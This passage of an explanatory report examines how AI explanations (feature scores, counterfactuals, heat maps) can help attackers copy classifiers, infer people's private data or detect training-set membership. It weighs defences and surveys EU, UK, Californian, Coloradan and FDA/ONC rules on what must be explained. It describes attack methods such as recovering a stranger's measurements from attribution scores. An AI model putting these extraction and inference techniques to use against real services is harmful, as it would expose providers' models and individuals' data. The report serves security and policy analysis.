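AUTOLYCUS needs far fewer queries than earlier attacks to copy a tree, but its copy is only approximate and is most likely to miss the tree's rare branches. The comparison is also uneven because the earlier attacks needed outputs more detailed than a label, such as confidence scores or an identifier for the branch an input reached, whereas AUTOLYCUS started with a few real records of each type. On a breast-cancer dataset, a copy trained on a handful of such records was already fairly good before the attacker sent any queries.

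AUTOLYCUS failed on images because a score for a single pixel is uninformative. Heat maps can still help an attacker who trains the copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes this general approach. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one such experiment, by Anli Yan and others, adding explanations improved copies of image classifiers by 1.25 to 1.53 percentage points on two easy datasets and by 7.45 to 9.25 points on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

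### How much the explanation adds

A successful attack that uses explanations may owe its success to something else. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define *marginal leakage* as the difference that the explanation makes to an otherwise identical attack:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success, such as the fidelity of the copy, and A is the attacker. In both cases the attacker has the model's ordinary outputs o, background knowledge K and a budget of Q queries, but the attacker has the explanations e only in the first. Another way to make the comparison is to fix the fidelity and count the queries saved.

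In the lending example, how much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what else the lender reveals. If the lender returns exact scores, the attacker can work out the two weights and the constant with three queries, so an exact counterfactual saves only two. If it returns only "approved" or "refused", the attacker has to find two points on the boundary by repeated halving, which takes about 40 queries for six-digit accuracy, and the same counterfactual saves almost all of them.

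Many published comparisons don't isolate this difference. In the census experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues, the copy trained on 8,059 ordinary answers had a fidelity of only 81%. It predicted people's actual incomes with 76.06% accuracy, which is about the share of people in the dataset who earn $50,000 or less, so it had probably learned to give everyone the same answer. The ordinary copy in their credit-default experiment shows the same pattern. A competent attack without explanations would have done better, so these two comparisons exaggerate what the counterfactuals added. The COMPAS comparison does not seem to have this problem.

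Oksuz and colleagues give another example, a 2024 attack by Han Liu and others that detects whether an image was in a model's training set. The attack reached an AUC of about 0.92 with explanations. When Liu's team removed the explanations but kept their new way of querying the model, the attack still did much better than older ones.

Queries also vary in how much computation they require and how much information they return. One LIME explanation may require the provider to run the model thousands of times, and one gradient for a photograph may contain a million numbers. An attack that uses 10 queries may therefore yield far more information than one that uses 1,000.

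### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Most of these experiments assume that the service explains its answers to the attacker's own queries. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish this route from four others, which need different protections.

| Route | Where the explanation comes from | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service explains its answers to the attacker's queries | Less revealing explanations, query controls |
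| Attacker-derived | The attacker computes it from ordinary answers or on a surrogate | Limits on ordinary answers |
| Secondary disclosure | The attacker gets a report written for somebody else | Secure storage, access rules, deletion |
| Privileged access | The attacker has access meant for developers or auditors | Restrictions on internal access |
| Released global artifact | The provider publishes a simple model that approximates the hidden one | Privacy tests before publication |

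A provider that refuses to explain anything can still face an attack that uses explanations, because the attacker can produce them. LIME needs only a model's answers, so anyone who can query the model can run LIME on it. An attacker can also train a surrogate model and explain that instead. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) tested this in attacks that reconstruct the image behind a prediction. Reconstructions that used the attacker's heat maps were significantly better than those based on the prediction alone, and only slightly worse than those that used the target's own.

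An explanation computed from a model's ordinary answers cannot contain more information about the model than those answers did, though it helps an attacker use them. Refusing to release explanations therefore protects least against people with plenty of query access, such as a clinic with a subscription to the eye-screening model. A defendant who gets a single risk score can't run LIME on the model, so the refusal leaves them with no explanation.

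### What a report reveals about the person in it

Explanations can also expose people's data. In the secondary-disclosure route, the person who asked for the decision, the person it concerns and the attacker may all be different. A hospital might send a patient's explanation report to a software supplier to investigate an error, or a defendant might post one online. The sender may think the report is anonymous because it lists only feature scores, not the underlying facts.

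If a rule is linear, the scores reveal a person's measurements to anyone who knows the weights and the reference. Suppose an attacker has worked out the lender's weights (3, 4) and reference (2, 2) by submitting invented applications, and then obtains a stranger's report with the scores 1.5 and −2. Dividing the scores by the weights gives 0.5 and −0.5, and adding the reference gives the stranger's measurements, 2.5 and 1.5. The same calculation could reveal the number of previous convictions behind a criminal risk score or a blood-sugar reading behind a medical one.

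Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, showed that a version of this works on more complicated models. They tested explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM on six real datasets and four types of model. Their first attacker had a set of similar records, sent 100 queries, and trained a model to predict a person's data from their explanation scores. The estimates were off by 10% on average. The second attacker had no such records and compared the person's scores with those of randomly generated inputs. With 100 queries, this attacker could reconstruct at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. The features that mattered most to the decision were generally the easiest to recover.

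The victim's record does not have to be in the training data, so protecting the training data does not prevent this attack. Leaving a sensitive fact out of the model may not protect it either. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Vasisht Duddu and Antoine Boutet, who inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations even when the model had never used those attributes, because other features were correlated with them.

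Explanations can also reveal whether someone's record was in the training set, which is sensitive if, for example, everyone in the set had the same disease. One method measures the distance between a person's data and the counterfactual, which may differ between people the model was trained on and everybody else. In the strongest result Oksuz and colleagues report, on credit applications, it identified about 5% of the people in the training set while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not. In several tests on other datasets, it did little better than guessing.

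### Do explanations make transfer attacks stronger?

A copy made using explanations could serve as the surrogate in a transfer attack. The attack would probably work, because perturbations carry over best between models whose gradients are similar, and Milli and colleagues trained their copies to match the target's gradients.

Direct evidence is scarce, however. Oksuz and colleagues compare 13 studies that used explanations to copy models. The results they list are mostly fidelity, accuracy and query counts, and none is the success rate of adversarial examples made on the copy and submitted to the target. The closest experiment, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), produced practically exact copies of small image classifiers, and adversarial examples made on these copies fooled the originals every time. But the attack used no explanations, so the result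 shows only how useful a near-perfect copy is once an attacker has one. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) uses explanations to alter images, but its attacker already has the target's internals.

Explanations may give attackers little extra help with image models. Some query attacks on commercial services already succeed within about 20 queries, so explanations can save few, and gradients gave the smallest advantage in copying the large networks that such services use. Explanations reveal much more about small tabular models. A better copy of such a model is of little use to someone like the defendant, who can't change most of the inputs, but it would be more useful to a competitor or to an applicant who can easily change the facts that affect the decision.

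For some inputs, an attacker does not need a copy of the model, because a counterfactual explanation already shows a change that reverses the decision. For example, a service that returned an almost identical retinal photograph with the opposite result would be providing an adversarial example.

### Defences and what they cost the recipient

Adding noise to explanations, the obvious defence against copying, has a poor record. When Oksuz and colleagues tested AUTOLYCUS with fresh random noise added to the boundaries in each LIME report, the copies improved because the noise led the attacker to try a wider range of inputs. Noise that stayed the same across queries also helped the attacker slightly. Stronger noise could stop the attack, but it damaged the explanations more than it hindered copying and made some reported boundaries mathematically impossible. In another test that they cite, a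 small deliberate distortion of image explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points.

Noise works better for hiding who was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that DeepLeak, a 2026 study of 15 explanation methods, reduced this leakage by 46.5% to 95% by clipping, masking or adding noise to the scores. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average, by the study's own measure. The results may differ so much because someone copying a model can average out errors over many queries, while someone checking whether one person's record was in the training data depends on fine details of one explanation.

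*Private counterfactuals* are a more formal defence based on *differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that no single person's record can affect the output by much. In *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems*, Ezzeddine (2024) describes building differential privacy into the program that generates the counterfactuals, so that they no longer follow the confidential data closely. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) tested this approach against copying. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it reduced the fidelity of the copies towards the level that attackers reach without counterfactuals, and the explanations kept some of their usefulness.

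Less precise explanations are less useful to the applicant. Suppose randomness changes the lender's advice from (1.36, 1.48) to (1.31, 1.48). An applicant who follows the changed advice will score −0.15, and the lender will refuse again. The lender could avoid this by recommending a point safely past the boundary, such as (1.5, 1.7), but the applicant would then have to do more than necessary. Offering fewer alternatives also reduces leakage, since Aïvodji and colleagues found that several varied counterfactuals per query produced better copies of the model. But an applicant who cannot follow the first suggestion may need a second.

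Training the model with differential privacy limits what its explanations can reveal about the training data, but it does not stop an attacker from copying the model or reading a new patient's data from a leaked report. Protecting only the ordinary outputs is also not enough. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test of MemGuard, a defence that alters a model's confidence scores to hide who was in the training set. In that test, attacks that used the unprotected explanations still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89.

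Query limits do not burden an affected person, such as a patient or defendant, who needs an explanation of only one decision. They are harder to set for a clinic that screens dozens of patients a day. A limit of 1,000 explanations would not have prevented any of the attacks in the AUTOLYCUS table, and Aïvodji and colleagues copied the COMPAS network with about 90% fidelity using 250. They point out that their attack can send all its queries in one batch, without adapting to the answers, so it would be hard for anyone monitoring the queries to distinguish it from normal use.

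Access control is the main defence against leaked reports. Providers can store reports securely, restrict who can open them, log access and delete them once nobody needs them. These measures don't make the explanation less accurate for the person it concerns. But patients and defendants have good reasons to pass their reports on, for example to a second doctor or a lawyer, and a provider cannot control what happens after that. Luo and colleagues suggest that people should also have a right to have explanations deleted.

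### Reasons in words and reasons in numbers

The attacks in this section use numbers, often with many digits, that the people receiving the explanations may not need. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and note that users find feature scores difficult to understand and counterfactuals much easier. Oksuz and colleagues add that an explanation can be useful to a person without the numerical structure that an attack needs.

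Rounding the numbers is usually not enough to hide the model. If the lender rounds its counterfactual to (1.4, 1.5), the attacker estimates the weights to be in the proportion 4 to 5 instead of 3 to 4. The two directions differ by less than two degrees. If the attacker built a copy from the rounded answer, it would have nearly the same rule, with a slightly inaccurate boundary.

The lender could instead write, "Both measurements were too low, and the second counted for more." From this, the attacker learns that both weights are positive and has reason to think the second is larger, but many rules fit that description. The applicant learns which facts mattered and can check whether they are correct, but doesn't learn how much they would have to change. To explain that in words, the lender would have to give a figure.

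Even so, a sentence can reveal what an attacker needs. The signs of the weights can be enough for an attack, as with the fraud filter, and telling an applicant that their income is "too low" reveals one of those signs. This hardly matters for a loan, since most applicants can guess that a higher income helps. For a retinal photograph, a sentence such as "there are signs of bleeding near the center of the retina" doesn't reveal which way to change any of a million pixels, and it gives the clinician something to look for in the image.

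Plain-language reasons should therefore reveal much less about a complex model than gradients or exact counterfactuals do, but this is mostly an inference from how the attacks work. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature privacy attacks on text explanations or language models. But if a service writes a different sentence for every small change in the input, an attacker could collect thousands of these sentences and use them to train a copy of the model.

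## What the law requires to be explained and what it lets a provider keep secret

A person's right to an explanation of a decision that affects them depends on where they live, who made the decision and how much a human contributed. The European Union has the broadest general rules, and its highest court has ruled on what a company must explain when it wants to keep its model secret.

### When a score counts as a decision

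The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. An organisation can automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

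The word "solely" creates a possible loophole when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could have explained little because it did not know how the score was calculated.

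The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this conclusion rested on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU was also concerned that people would otherwise lose their right to information about the logic behind the score. The National Law Review reports that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception for credit scoring.

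The same test could apply to the eye-screening model. A clinician who examines every photograph and sometimes overrules the model is making their own decision. If a clinic refers everyone the model flags and sends everyone else home, the decision is probably automated, even if a clinician signs the letter. The clinic would usually owe the explanation, because a supplier that runs a model on a clinic's behalf is normally a *processor*, acting on the instructions of the clinic as controller. SCHUFA's position differed because it ran its own scoring business.

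The defendant with a risk score has a weaker claim under data protection law. The use of personal data in criminal proceedings is generally covered by a separate directive, not the GDPR, and that directive's right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions.

### The refused phone contract

In the leading case on what a company must explain, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect a mistake. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

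An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic of its automated credit scoring, or at least to explain properly why it could not. The ruling was final, but CK still had to get it enforced. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, the company had given only limited explanations and relied on trade secrecy. The court handling the enforcement asked the CJEU exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

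The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. A general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough, because CK could not learn from it what had happened in her case.

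The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and a formula usually isn't, so handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Suppose the assessment combined 40 facts about CK. Even with the complete formula, she would have to find out what values the company had entered for her, do the calculation and work out which values had affected the result. If the company told her that it had counted an unpaid bill from a previous address, she could immediately check whether the bill was hers.

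The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court did not require this form, but its suggestion gives companies a fairly clear idea of what would satisfy the duty.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

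### Would a security claim succeed?

Dun & Bradstreet made a commercial argument and did not ask the Court to consider whether an explanation would help someone fool its model or copy it for an attack. The judgment therefore does not settle a security claim of this kind. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling 'procedures'* (Newman, 2025) reported that EU judges had never before been asked to resolve a conflict between the right of access and companies' right to protect their automated processes, so the CJEU had not ruled on such a claim earlier either.

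A provider could argue for withholding model internals on security grounds in two ways. It could present the model as a trade secret and cite the risk of attack as a reason to protect it. The dispute would then go to an authority or court, as Dun & Bradstreet's did. Or it could rely on a national law that restricts the right of access. Article 23 of the GDPR allows such restrictions for purposes like public security and preventing crime, but they must be necessary and proportionate, so a blanket refusal to explain anything would be hard to defend.

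The evidence in the previous sections suggests that the strength of a provider's security claim should depend on what the person is asking for. A provider has a good security argument against releasing the weights of a model like PubDef, whose defence fails completely once an attacker has them, but a much weaker one against telling CK that an unpaid bill counted against her. Because the GDPR does not require the release of weights, many security claims would be objections to a disclosure that nobody is entitled to.

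### Explanation and security in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that are already covered by the safety rules listed in Annex I. The others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts.

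*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a rejected borrower would ask the bank, not the company that built its model.

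Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if they are not solely automated. A bank employee who considers a score along with other evidence would still have to explain the score's role. This fills a gap in the GDPR, but the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc notes. It also requires less detail about the model. Explaining a system's role could mean saying only that the score was the main reason for refusal, not how the system arrived at it.

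The deployer may not know that anyway, which is why Article 13 matters. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and the known circumstances that could affect them. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps explain the output. Article 13 does not require the provider to hand over weights, but the provider cannot keep everything about its defences secret. Experiments by Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a provider loses little by saying that a model is defended.

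Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. It explicitly covers adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"), poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate. Article 15 does not require or forbid hiding the weights as one of these measures. A provider that relied on hidden weights alone would have trouble showing that its system was resilient, because transfer attacks can defeat an undefended model without access to its weights.

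Article 86 allows exceptions to the duty to explain only if they follow from EU law or from national law that complies with it. It would be odd to read the security duty in Article 15 as a general exception, because the Act applies both duties to the same kinds of system and Article 13 requires providers to disclose their security testing. Some providers may still cite Article 15 as a reason for refusing an explanation.

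Article 78 requires regulators, assessment bodies and others who receive information while applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. This makes it safer for a provider to let a regulator inspect a model. The article covers information that officials and assessors have obtained, so it does not entitle a bank to withhold an explanation from a borrower. The GDPR places a similar duty of secrecy on the staff of data protection authorities, who might receive the disputed material in a case like CK's.

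Article 86 does not cover Annex I products, which include medical devices. If the eye-screening model is high-risk only because it is a medical device, its patients have no right to an explanation under this article, although Articles 13 and 15 will eventually apply to the provider. Some medical systems may fall under both annexes, since Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients and some of these are probably medical devices. The defendant is better placed than the patient, because Annex III also lists tools that help a court apply the law to the facts of a case.

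Annex III also covers credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The fraud filter in the earlier example would therefore not be a high-risk credit system, and a customer could not use Article 86 to learn why it blocked a payment. Legislators dealt with the risk of helping fraudsters by leaving these systems out of the rules.

### When the right to an explanation begins

The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then postponed some of it. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The new dates are:

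| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15, for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 15, for Annex I products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 78 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not expressly changed |

The last row is awkward because the omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the Act has given people a right to an explanation since August 2026, the date the Austrian social ministry gave consumers before the change (Sozialministerium, 2025).

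That reading has two problems. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The omnibus also amended Article 111, which now exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect (December 2027 for Annex III systems), unless their design later changes significantly. If the exemption covers Article 86, a bank that keeps using today's credit model unchanged might never owe an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, so a court using an older risk score may have until then to comply.

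If the literal reading is right, deployers already owe explanations, but their suppliers do not yet have to give them the information Article 13 requires. A person refused credit in the EU today would do better to rely on the GDPR. The AI Act leaves GDPR rights in place, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

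The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow organisations to automate significant decisions more freely. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.

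Under the new UK rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, so a company should not be able to avoid the rules by having an employee merely approve each score. The new articles contain no specific exemption for trade secrets or model security, so a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation would have to use the general limits on the right of access. UK courts can take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them.

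California's rules cover businesses that use automated technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. The rules apply to these decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A business must give notice before using the technology. The notice must explain in plain language how the technology processes personal information, which categories of information affect the output, and how the business uses that output, according to the National Law Review. People can also ask about the logic behind a decision made about them.

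The exemption is broad. A notice does not have to include "trade secrets, or information that would compromise the business's ability to" prevent security incidents or resist fraud and other malicious acts. A provider could plausibly argue that an exact counterfactual would help an attacker build a surrogate, but it would have difficulty using that argument to withhold a list of the categories of data it uses. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency to remove the trade-secret protection from both the notices and the right of access, but the agency kept it. Unlike the CJEU's procedure, the exemption does not require a business to submit the secret to a court or regulator before withholding it.

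Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, even if the technology does not make those decisions alone.

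The deployer must describe an unfavourable decision and the technology's role in it, in plain language, within 30 days. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, as well as the types and sources of personal data used. The person can correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

Colorado's law is unusual in mentioning model weights. It requires that the human reviewer have enough information to understand the main factors behind a result, but it does not require anyone to reveal "model weights", proprietary source code or other trade secrets for this purpose. A provider worried about attacks would want roughly this distinction. However, the law does not expressly require the deployer to tell the affected person what the factors were. The state attorney general has to issue rules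 on what people must be told, and those rules could go further.

The law has separate exemptions for trade secrets and security. A deployer can withhold a trade secret but must tell the person that it has withheld something. It can also withhold information that "would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of cybersecurity" or fraud-prevention programmes "required by law". The words "required by law" probably limit this exemption a good deal. A bank could use it to protect the fraud controls the law requires it to have, but would find it harder to apply to an ordinary lending model. As in the EU, the law mostly doesn't cover decisions made by fraud-detection technology.

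If someone in Colorado doubts that the withheld information is a trade secret, they cannot sue under this law to find out. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation.

Neither state's rules help the patient or the defendant much. Colorado exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration and most healthcare providers covered by federal health-privacy law, though those providers must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. California's privacy law exempts health information covered by the same federal law. Colorado's law does not cover criminal justice, and California's rules apply to businesses rather than courts.

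### Separating the reasons from the model

These laws mostly require information about a decision and allow the provider to keep the model's weights and code. They differ in how much of the reasoning the affected person gets to see:

| Information | GDPR, for solely automated decisions | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data used | The person's own data that counted | Categories that affect the output | Types, categories and sources, on request |
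| How the data led to the result | Procedure and principles actually applied | Logic of the technology, except protected details | Role of the technology; main factors go to the human reviewer |
| How a change would alter the result | Suggested by the CJEU | Not specified | Not specified |
| Weights and code | Not normally needed; disputed secrets go to a court or authority | Can be withheld as trade secrets | Can be withheld as trade secrets |

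The eye-screening model's reasons are easy to separate from its weights, because describing what it found in the retina reveals almost nothing about the weights. In a simple scoring rule, the two are much harder to separate. If each previous conviction adds two points to a risk score, telling a defendant how much a conviction counted reveals a weight.

The explanation the CJEU suggested can also reveal the most about such a rule, as in the earlier lending example. A lender can reveal less by describing a realistic change to one fact, such as a higher income, which is probably also more useful to the applicant. But it cannot say how much more income would have been enough without revealing a point on or near its decision boundary.

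The GDPR entitles people to explanations only of decisions about themselves, which limits what any one person can learn about a model. A lender does not have to explain its response to a thousand invented applicants, although many of the extraction experiments assumed that kind of access. People can still pool their explanations, so an authority weighing a secrecy claim would need to consider how much one more explanation would reveal beyond those already given. Even if that explanation would provide enough information to complete a copy of the model, the person requesting it may be entitled to it and need it as much as earlier applicants needed theirs.

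A defendant may need a model's error rates to contest a score, but these are harder to obtain under these rules. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires a company to explain how it used one person's data, and Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to give accuracy figures to the deployer. A defendant could therefore receive a correct explanation of their own score and still not learn how often the model is wrong.

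## Medical decision support: what regulators, clinicians and patients are told

Suppose the company behind the eye-screening model wants to sell it to clinics in the United States and Europe. Medical-device rules require the company to disclose a good deal about the model, mostly to a regulator or assessor. The clinic gets less information, and the patient may get only a result.

### What the company tells the FDA

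The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them, and created a legal category for similar products. The maker of a product in this category must give the FDA a full technical description of the software, including its algorithms, along with clinical results and a process for managing security weaknesses. The label must state what images the software needs, what its outputs mean, and how it performed and on which patients. The label does not have to describe the algorithm, and federal law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn from an application.

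The label's performance figures come from trials like *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The system flagged 87.2% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

A clinic can use those two numbers to estimate its own results. If 100 of its next 1,000 patients have the disease, the system should find about 87 of them, miss 13, and flag about 84 healthy people, so roughly half of the flagged patients would be healthy. The clinic could not work this out from the weights, but to rely on this estimate it needs to know whether its patients and cameras resemble those in the trial.

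A federal law in force since 2023 requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan for newly discovered weaknesses, supply patches and give the FDA a list of the software components they used. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains how to document this and asks for an analysis of likely threats. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers attacks on the models themselves, including inputs altered to cause a wrong classification, copying of the model, and poisoned training data. As under the AI Act, hiding the weights would on its own be a poor defense against altered inputs.

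### When a clinician must be able to check the reasoning

Some decision-support software escapes FDA regulation altogether if it explains itself well enough. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency now interprets it. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
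2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is the nearest thing in US device law to a duty to explain. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the intended use and patients, identifying the inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. That description should cover the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also show anything relevant about the individual patient, such as a missing test result. The FDA wants this background "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary".

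In one of its examples, a developer does not qualify for the exemption because it discloses too little about its program. The program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer says it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and summarizes the algorithm's performance. But it does not adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record, how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The clinician therefore cannot review the basis for the recommendation, so the program is a device.

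In effect, the law lets developers sell software without explaining it to clinicians, but they then have to submit it to the FDA and satisfy the agency. An explanation to clinicians does not have to include weights or code, and even the request for key variables concerns the reasons for one recommendation.

The eye-screening company does not have this choice, because its model analyses a medical image and so fails the first criterion however well the company explains it. The detailed advice on explaining recommendations to clinicians therefore does not apply to one of the kinds of model that clinicians find hardest to understand. The FDA can require good labelling for such a device, but the statute does not make independent review by a clinician a condition of selling it.

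The agency revised this guidance on 6 and 29 January 2026. The second revision made only a minor correction, but the first relaxed two positions from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Software that gives a single recommendation can now avoid regulation, and so can some software that gives a risk score. The FDA says it will not enforce device requirements against a program that offers the only clinically appropriate option and otherwise meets the criteria. One example is a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a device, because the FDA thinks a clinician would be unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

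This relaxation matters for secrecy because simple risk scores are the easiest models to copy from their explanations. A developer that wants the exemption has to identify the inputs and help clinicians understand how the logic applied to a patient. For a score with a dozen factors, that could reveal a good part of the rule. The attacker would usually be a competitor, since patients have little to gain from falsifying inputs such as blood pressure.

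### The label inside the health record

Many hospital models are built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes and test results. A second set of federal rules has covered these models since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

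Under ONC's rule, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", which the industry calls a *model card*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to get a plain-language description, on screen or through a link. The attributes did not include the model's weights or architecture. The health department's announcement (HHS, 2023) said the rule would let clinical users assess algorithms for "fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness, and safety". Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

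ONC has abolished the model card. A final rule published in October 2026 removes the source attributes and the accompanying duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, effective 28 December 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that federal certification will also stop checking whether developers monitor their models for *drift*, a decline in performance as patients or practices change.

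Security was not among the main reasons for the proposal to remove the label. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the label during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, which seems a good answer to the complaint that clinicians did not open it.

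From the end of December, hospitals that want these details will have to ask for them in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them and accept a confidentiality clause in return. A small clinic may have to take what the supplier offers. Nonalgorithmic also warns that many tools inside the record fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves the discrimination rule as the only federal minimum standard for them.

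The eye-screening company would have had to provide the label only if its model came as part of certified record software. A clinic that bought the model separately would always have had to rely on the FDA label and on asking its own questions.

### The Epic sepsis model

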